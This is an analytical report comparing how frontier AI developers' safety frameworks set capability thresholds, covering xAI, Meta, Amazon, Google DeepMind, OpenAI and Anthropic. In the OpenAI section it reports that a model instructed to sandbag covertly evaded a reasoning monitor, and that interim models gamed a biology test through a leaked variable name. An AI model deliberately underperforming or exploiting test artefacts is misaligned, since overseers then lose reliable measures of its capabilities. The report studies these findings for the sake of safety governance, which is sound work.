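xAI also did not hold strictly to the limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company dismissed concerns about the MASK result of Grok Code Fast 1 because it had built the model for coding, an exception that the framework does not contain. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still cited the December framework in April. The version that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June contains neither limit. It refers to "risk tiers" and to thresholds without setting out either.

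Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, is a less direct measure of danger than xAI's threshold of 1 in 20, though crossing it only requires Magic to put proper tests and safeguards in place. Magic scored just 14% on risk analysis.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven of the twelve policies as addressing elicitation. Magic's and xAI's are not among them, so some of the most explicit numbers came from companies that had made no commitment on how hard they would test.

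### Thresholds written in words

Meta published the second version of its framework in April 2026, alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model, as Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The company starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each one, it describes one or more threat scenarios that could lead to it, and then the abilities a model would need to contribute. It tests for those abilities and assigns the model a risk level.

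One of the outcomes in Meta's framework is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In this scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI. The month is useful because it describes the difficulty of an actual attack. "Significantly less" is harder to apply. If a model did the work for 80% of the human team's cost, reasonable assessors could disagree about whether it qualified.

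The biological scenarios have no equivalent figure. In one, small groups with low or moderate skill gain "sufficient scientific capabilities" to succeed at complex laboratory work.

In Meta's scheme, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is critical if further development alone could do so, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use their judgement to assign the level.

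In version 1.1, Meta promised to "stop development" at the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk. Under version 2, it may continue if it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The practical difference could be small, but the newer text states the conditions for continuing first.

Amazon has a single threshold in each of three areas. A model crosses the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons threshold if it provides "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if a moderately skilled attacker can use it to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.

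These thresholds are high, and Amazon publishes no lower ones. A model that occasionally helped a non-expert make a weapon would arguably fall short of "reliably", but one would hope for a response well before that point. Amazon notes that controlled trials can measure uplift numerically, but gives no figure for how much uplift would be material. It plans to use benchmarks, uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, but names no particular test.

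Amazon's framework describes what happens after a model crosses a threshold more clearly than it defines the threshold. Amazon will not deploy such a model until it has appropriate safeguards, which senior leaders must approve. The framework dates from the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied it in their January evaluation of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite model, which covered the same three areas.

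Even if frameworks agreed on an amount of uplift, it would mean different things because they use different baselines. Amazon measures uplift against "other publicly available research or tools", with internet search as its example. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. If 10% of novices finished a laboratory task with a search engine, 25% with a rival's public chatbot and 30% with a new model, the uplift would be 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the chatbot. Amazon's wording leaves open whether the chatbot counts as a tool.

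### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has the most developed early warning system of these five companies, but its framework contains no numerical values for the warnings. The system is based on what the company calls Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company analyses the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so.

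The CBRN level in Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) describes a model that gives people with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber level has similar wording. Because expected harm combines probability and severity, these descriptions are closer to a risk tolerance than most capability thresholds are. They also need more interpretation, because no test score directly measures expected harm. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% for its qualitative risk tolerance because the text they assessed did not define "severe harm".

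The level for automating AI research is more concrete. A model reaches this level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google could check this against its own budgets, but outsiders could not easily do so.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company normally runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each critical level. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

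As a hypothetical example, suppose the company believes that a score of 80% on a cyber test would indicate the critical level, and that models gain at most 20 points between assessments. It would set the alert at 60%. A model that scored 62% would trigger a closer look and a response plan, even though it was probably well short of the critical level. The design is sensible, but an outsider who knows neither the alert score nor the critical score can't judge whether the buffer is wide enough.

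The April revision also made the alerts more flexible. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defined alert thresholds for the early warning evaluations, but for AI research the company could use information about its own progress instead of scores. Version 3.1 lets alerts in general draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. An alert may now depend partly on judgement, which could make it a better warning but also makes it harder to check.

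The other change concerns what happens after a model reaches an alert threshold. Under version 3.0, if the model was still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind might add further assessments. Under version 3.1, it may also update the alert threshold, provided that it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level distant. This can be reasonable, since a cautious first threshold will sometimes trigger an alert too soon. But the company would be changing the threshold after seeing the result, and outsiders would not notice without published values.

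The framework doesn't promise to publish the values in advance. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to inform the relevant government authorities, and may include evaluation results and details of its test design. On its website, the company refers readers to separate safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, for its full results. If such a report stated only whether the model had reached the alert threshold, readers could not tell how far the model was from it.

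Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" harm that falls short of severe, one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control. Both are described in words, without scores. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked levels and a stricter security standard improvements, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

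Google DeepMind's security standard uses numbers as grades of protection, not measurements, broadly following a scale from the think tank RAND. The company recommends "Security level 2+" for models that reach its CBRN, cyber or manipulation capability levels, and security levels 3 and 4 for its two AI research capability levels. It can also accept less if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches the protection others give to similar models.

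The table sets the five companies' wording side by side. For Google DeepMind and Amazon it shows the CBRN threshold.

| Company and version | Threshold | Number | Named test | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, causing expected harm "at severe scale" | None | None | At an alert, assess the risk and plan a response; at the critical level, approve a safety case before external release |
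| Meta, April 2026 | Could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | 75% in any category, as a first screen for cyber risk | Simple hacking challenges, ten attempts each | Harder tests after the screen; safeguards before deployment if the risk is high |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Material uplift" that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon | None | None | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards |
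| xAI, December 2025 | Share of restricted questions answered; rate of dishonest answers | Under 1 in 20; under 1 in 2 | Internal question set; MASK | Both limits are criteria for deployment |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unspecified "risk tiers" | None | None | Proceed only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |
| Magic, as scored by SaferAI | General coding ability | 50% | LiveCodeBench | Put a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards in place |

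### Whether the 2026 revisions added numbers

Many of the framework versions that SaferAI scored are now out of date, as are those graded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025). The grading sheet compared five companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since revised their frameworks, and OpenAI was still rewriting its own in August 2026.

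The revised frameworks have not generally become more numerical. Meta now has its 75% screen, but Google DeepMind has added levels described in words, and xAI has dropped both of its limits. Anthropic still describes its capability thresholds in terms such as "significantly help".

The institute's safety indexes give a broader view of the same period. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern frameworks. These are the results for the five companies with full frameworks:

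| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Recommendation on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Make them measurable, tiered by risk and externally enforceable |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Make them measurable and tiered by risk |
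| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Make them measurable and tiered by risk |
| xAI | D | F | D | Link them to binding safeguards |

The overall grades also cover matters such as military use and whistleblowing, so a change in grade is weak evidence about thresholds. The advice in the last column is more useful. The Future of Life Institute asked four of the five companies for measurable or quantitative thresholds, and told the other four in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

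This broadly agrees with the SaferAI study, though the two assessments are not entirely independent, since the index's four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The assessments do rank some companies differently. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because it credited only explicit commitments in the framework and found Google DeepMind's wording more discretionary.

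xAI's low grade has little to do with a lack of numbers. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, when the company's framework still had both limits. The index criticises xAI because no procedure connected a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

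## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put in numbers?

xAI published numerical limits without a procedure for acting on them, and OpenAI has done almost the reverse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in detail who examines a model's test results and who decides what to do about them, but it contains no test score that would trigger a response. Some of the scores appear later, in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives them for biology. Its text gives none for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

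### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what 2021 tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. Nuclear weapons and deliberate underperformance on tests are among the Research Categories, which have no capability thresholds yet.

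Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

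OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted tests it could repeat often because it now improves models frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has "pre-determined to indicate that a deployment may have reached a capability threshold".

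The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment.

If the model has reached the threshold, the advisory group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could still occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing or finds the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it.

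The test score plays a limited part in the group's decision. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that it lacks the capability. If the model scores above one, OpenAI does not commit the group to any particular step. The group would presumably have to choose between its other two options, but OpenAI does not say so, and the decision "also reflects holistic judgment".

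### What the framework's own numbers do

The framework does contain quantities, but most of them define its scope or fix a baseline.

| Quantity | Function |
|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Defines "severe harm", and so which capabilities OpenAI tracks |
| The tools available in 2021 | Baseline for how much a model helps a novice in biology or chemistry |
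| OpenAI researchers' output in 2024 | Baseline for High self-improvement |
| A generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Defines Critical self-improvement |
| One year | Term of advisory group members, and the longest gap between reviews of the framework |

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, and the definition of severe harm gives only the severity. One evaluator could decide that safeguards leaving a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an event "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while another could require a chance of 1 in a million.

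The one-fifth criterion is the only number that describes what a model must achieve. The model must cause a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it would have taken at the 2024 pace, and must keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three, a model at the threshold would produce about three generations in 13 weeks, equal to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

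Assessors would need the company's records of when it trained each model and how good each one was, because no test of a finished model could detect this. They would have to separate the AI's contribution from that of extra chips or staff, and agree on what counts as a generation. For example, three improvements in 12 weeks is one every four weeks, which meets the criterion. If assessors decide that only two were large enough to count, the pace is one every six weeks, or about 3.3 times the 2024 speed, and the model does not meet it.

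OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the duty to halt development would indeed begin only after the acceleration had lasted for months. The framework also includes a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no number or test for it.

### Indicative thresholds in biology

The Astra card contains ten indicative thresholds, all for biology. The table shows eight of them and omits two because OpenAI is retiring their tests. For the High tests, the figure in brackets counts refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses dangerous questions would otherwise look less capable than it is. For the Critical tests, the table gives the best result from any version of Astra that OpenAI tested.

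| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | High | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | High | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Predicting which variants of a virus's shell will package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
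| Predicting the effect of changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The last three tests in the table were new in this card, so OpenAI did not publish their thresholds in advance for Astra. OpenAI had been working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra, but it does not say when it chose the new thresholds. These thresholds may not apply to the next model, because OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

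TroubleshootingBench is an example of how OpenAI sets a threshold. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, then wrote three questions about each by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. With only 12 people, that figure depends heavily on roughly the third-best score, so a different group could have changed it by several points.

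Still, a threshold based on human scores is hard to adjust after seeing the model's result. OpenAI's main choice is which human score to use. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, well below the 31% that OpenAI used as its estimate of the 80th percentile. The thresholds for the newest Critical tests are not based on human scores. OpenAI calls setting them "difficult" and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the test of viral evolution.

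Counting refusals as successes can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, below the threshold of 48. OpenAI also counted 16 refusals and incomplete answers as successes, which brought the total to 54. This is the cautious choice, and OpenAI made it in earlier cards too, but a company that reported only the raw score would have had one fewer result above the threshold.

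OpenAI reports Astra's ProtocolQA result as below the 54% threshold. But if each of the 108 questions is treated as a separate pass-or-fail trial, the 95% interval around the adjusted score runs from about 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. OpenAI does not state whether the estimate or the upper bound needs to be below the threshold.

After the adjustment, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. OpenAI publishes no rule for how many of the thresholds a model must exceed. A rule requiring one, two or three would have given the same result here, so the decision doesn't show which OpenAI would apply in a closer case.

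OpenAI may soon face a closer case. It is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judged in July that TroubleshootingBench was not approaching saturation. Without those two tests, Astra would have been above one threshold and below the other.

### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model can earn up to 16 marks for progress on each of 41 flaws, with full marks for running code of its own choosing. OpenAI combines the marks from five attempts at each flaw and averages the results. A model that fully exploited 20 flaws and earned half marks on the other 21 would score 74%.

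Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI warns that Astra's memory of old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 more recent vulnerabilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had also changed the scoring since the GPT-5.6 card. This change raised scores slightly, so an older threshold would have needed recalculating.

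The card's text gives no indicative threshold for ExploitBench or any other cyber test. OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows how fast the models are improving but not how far either is from a threshold. OpenAI has also retired the two tests it used for High capability, an internal set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, because it considers them saturated.

Based on benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. An ExploitBench score alone could not have settled the question, because ExploitBench gives the model known flaws in one piece of software. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and the other requires it to carry out novel attacks from start to finish.

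OpenAI has a threshold for self-improvement, but the card's text doesn't give the number. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as "still being below our indicative threshold for High capability". That is 32 of the 41 bugs, so the threshold could be anywhere from 33 (about 80%) to 41, and readers can't tell whether a successor that fixed one more bug would reach it.

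OpenAI describes the four other self-improvement tests in the text without giving indicative thresholds. In one, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI gives the best human result, 72.38%, for comparison but doesn't explain what would follow if a model beat it.

The original 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, which would have given readers a rough idea of where a model stood. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they played no part in its operational decisions. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that these levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The debugging result supports this objection, since "not High" now covers everything from a harmless model to one that is a single bug short of the threshold.

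### Thresholds for safeguards

For each safeguard, OpenAI identifies a measure of its effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold". The framework lists possible measures, including how often testers succeed with given resources, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, and how many harmful actions the monitors catch. It gives no required value for any of them.

The Astra card adds results, but its text gives no thresholds to compare them with. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Whether 82.9% is good enough depends on how dangerous the remaining answers were and on the standard OpenAI had set. That standard may be in the internal Safeguards Report, which the card summarizes. OpenAI withholds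 some of the report's details because they could help attackers.

Stein-Perlman made this criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, soon after the 2025 version appeared. He thought the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But he found that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". He was also moderately worried about the capability thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. The Astra card contains much more evidence about safeguards than he had then, but it still sets no standard for that evidence to meet.

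OpenAI has published one numerical rule for responding to danger, but it is outside the framework and concerns incidents rather than capabilities. The rule appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a system that monitors models during training and testing and alerts staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

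### Why OpenAI relies on judgement

One reason OpenAI gives is that any single round of tests sets a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools may bring out more ability later. The other is that it wants the advisory group to consider how sound each test's method is.

The Astra card describes two sets of unreliable scores that a purely mechanical rule would have accepted. In one of the biology tests OpenAI is retiring, a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out that only one would, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI also found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find software flaws, could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw.

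These are strong reasons to let people overrule a score, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the framework. OpenAI could publish each threshold in advance and require the advisory group to explain any departure from it. The biology section of the Astra card already comes close to this, but it was published with the model rather than in advance.

Interpreting a low score also requires judgement. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

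Astra was instructed to do this, so the result is not evidence that it would do so by itself. But the framework's remedies for underperformance are better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on the score. The size of that bound could matter a great deal, because adding 16 points would raise Astra's debugging score from 78% to 94%, possibly above the unpublished threshold.

### The marginal risk clause

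The framework's marginal risk clause also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

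None of these conditions has a number. Suppose a rival's release raises the expected number of attacks from one to ten per century, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another half an attack. That is 5% of ten but 50% of one, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is meaningful. The promise to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's adds little if the rival is careless, because OpenAI could meet it by stopping 25 in 100 attempts when the rival stops 20.

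The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because anyone can check it. But competitors' conduct can influence a decision without a public acknowledgement. The advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and the framework does not require a separate announcement when it does. An attentive reader might still find out from the reasoning OpenAI promises to publish for major deployments.

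### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document has three tiers for most risks and describes all of them in words.

The scope now includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. Yet Tiers 2 and 3 for biology and cybersecurity repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI included much smaller harms without lowering its capability thresholds, which suggests that its figures for harm have little influence on where it sets those thresholds.

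OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds for decision-making", but they consist of descriptions and examples, with no test or score. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. A risk tolerance combines probability and severity, but the document includes neither the estimates nor the level of risk OpenAI would accept. The tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, leave out the one-fifth criterion.

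OpenAI explains in the document that some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them does not establish that a model has it. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This cautious policy makes the indicative thresholds more important, because they help determine when OpenAI considers a capability ruled out.

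In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI said the revision would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the capabilities of future models. It did not mention publishing indicative or efficacy thresholds in the announcement.

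## What do Anthropic's policy and model cards put in numbers?

Anthropic's first policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, tied a set response to a test result, which OpenAI's framework does not do. It listed tasks for measuring autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least 10% of attempts. Anthropic removed this rule in October 2024, and its current policy specifies no test or passing score. Its model cards give some tests and passing scores, but they rely mainly on expert judgement for the most serious capabilities.

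Six of the eight revisions since 2023 have changed the thresholds:

| Version | Main changes to the thresholds |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Drops the replication rule; adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Merges the AI research thresholds; adds sabotage by AI systems; removes radiological and nuclear weapons |
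| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies what doubling the rate of AI progress means |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold to cases where overall progress speeds up |

### The 2023 rule and its removal

The replication rule was cautious. If the list had ten tasks, a model that succeeded 10% of the time at five of them and never at the rest would reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%. Anthropic would then have had to bring in the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, the next of its AI Safety Levels.

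Measuring a 10% success rate takes many attempts, though. If testers try a task ten times, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail every attempt about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A model exactly at the threshold, with a 10% success rate on five of the ten tasks and zero on the others, would record a success on all five only about 12% of the time (0.65^5), so the testers would usually miss it. They would need 29 attempts at each task for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on that task.

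The 2023 policy also set numbers for testing, as Anthropic notes in its changelog. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation and establish a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. A model had to be far enough below a threshold that one with six times as much effective compute would still not reach it. If a company tests at every fourfold increase, this buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare.

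Anthropic gave several reasons for the change in 2024. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be much stricter than the real danger required. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic had wanted some threshold for replication in place while it worked out the threat, but had since concluded that the abilities in question did not call for ASL-3. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

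Anthropic had not known how to measure the sixfold buffer. In its review of the policy's first year, it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

These are reasonable grounds for replacing the 2023 numbers, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic put no new ones in the policy. For instance, board approval would not be a problem if staff could update a public list of tests and log each change.

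Anthropic replaced the tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. This is stricter than a passing score in one respect, because a model whose results raise no concern still needs a positive argument for its safety. But the company decides how far is sufficient, and it can do so after seeing the results.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be the more sensible way to organise the work, but it removed a deadline for choosing tests before they were needed.

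### The AI research threshold: a number without a test

The most numerical threshold in later versions of the policy concerns AI research. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The upper level was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

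At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, models would use up the old sixfold buffer in about six months, or in three months at the threshold rate.

This is far more definite than "significantly help", but no test of a model can produce the figure, because it describes the speed of a whole research effort over a year. To apply it, assessors would have to estimate how much algorithms had improved, convert that into an equivalent amount of computing power, and judge how much of the gain AI had caused. The baseline is also an estimate. A true baseline of 25-fold a year would put the threshold at 625-fold, and one of 45-fold would put it at 2,025-fold.

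Version 3.0 kept only the upper level. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that this also removed a duty attached to the lower level, which was to produce an affirmative case explaining how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. So Anthropic removed the threshold around the time its models were getting close to it. It still analysed the danger, however. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

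Under the current wording, from July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. In the second, AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares the rate of improvement with both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and the rate it would otherwise expect.

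Doubling the rate here means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, giving ninefold growth, so doubling the rate requires 81-fold growth. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress in that example, from threefold to ninefold, while computing power still grew threefold, total growth would be 27-fold. That is 9 to the power of 1.5, so the overall rate would be only one and a half times the original.

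The July revision also established that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely preventing a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI assistance restored it, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic would not count this, because the trend might simply continue. This rule fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold is met. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

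The current wording has the advantage of letting Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, whereas OpenAI's criterion of one-fifth of the time takes months to satisfy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic used a stock-market filing on 10 November to declare the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, a day after saying that its newest model did not meet it.

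### What the model cards add

The biology and chemistry thresholds give quantities only in their footnotes. The more demanding threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of a "small" number, and says the team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes. These details make the scenario easier to picture, but they can't be used to score a test.

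Test scores appear only in the model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives evaluation thresholds for three kinds of automated test under the heading "notable capability". All of them concern known biological weapons, which fall under CB-1, the less demanding of the two thresholds.

| Test | Evaluation threshold | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
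| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | "Low concern": all five criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic probably published most of these figures before it tested this model. It says it described all three kinds of test in detail in earlier cards, and the experts' average on the virology test is the same 22.1% that appears in OpenAI's card. OpenAI set its own threshold at 31% on what seems to be the same test. Anthropic's figure is more cautious, but the choice no longer matters because Mythos 5.1 scored well above both.

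These scores did not lead to new safeguards. Anthropic had already been treating earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, without being certain that they did, and it applied the same kind of protections to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says in the card that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves testers time but gives outsiders less information about how far beyond the threshold a model is.

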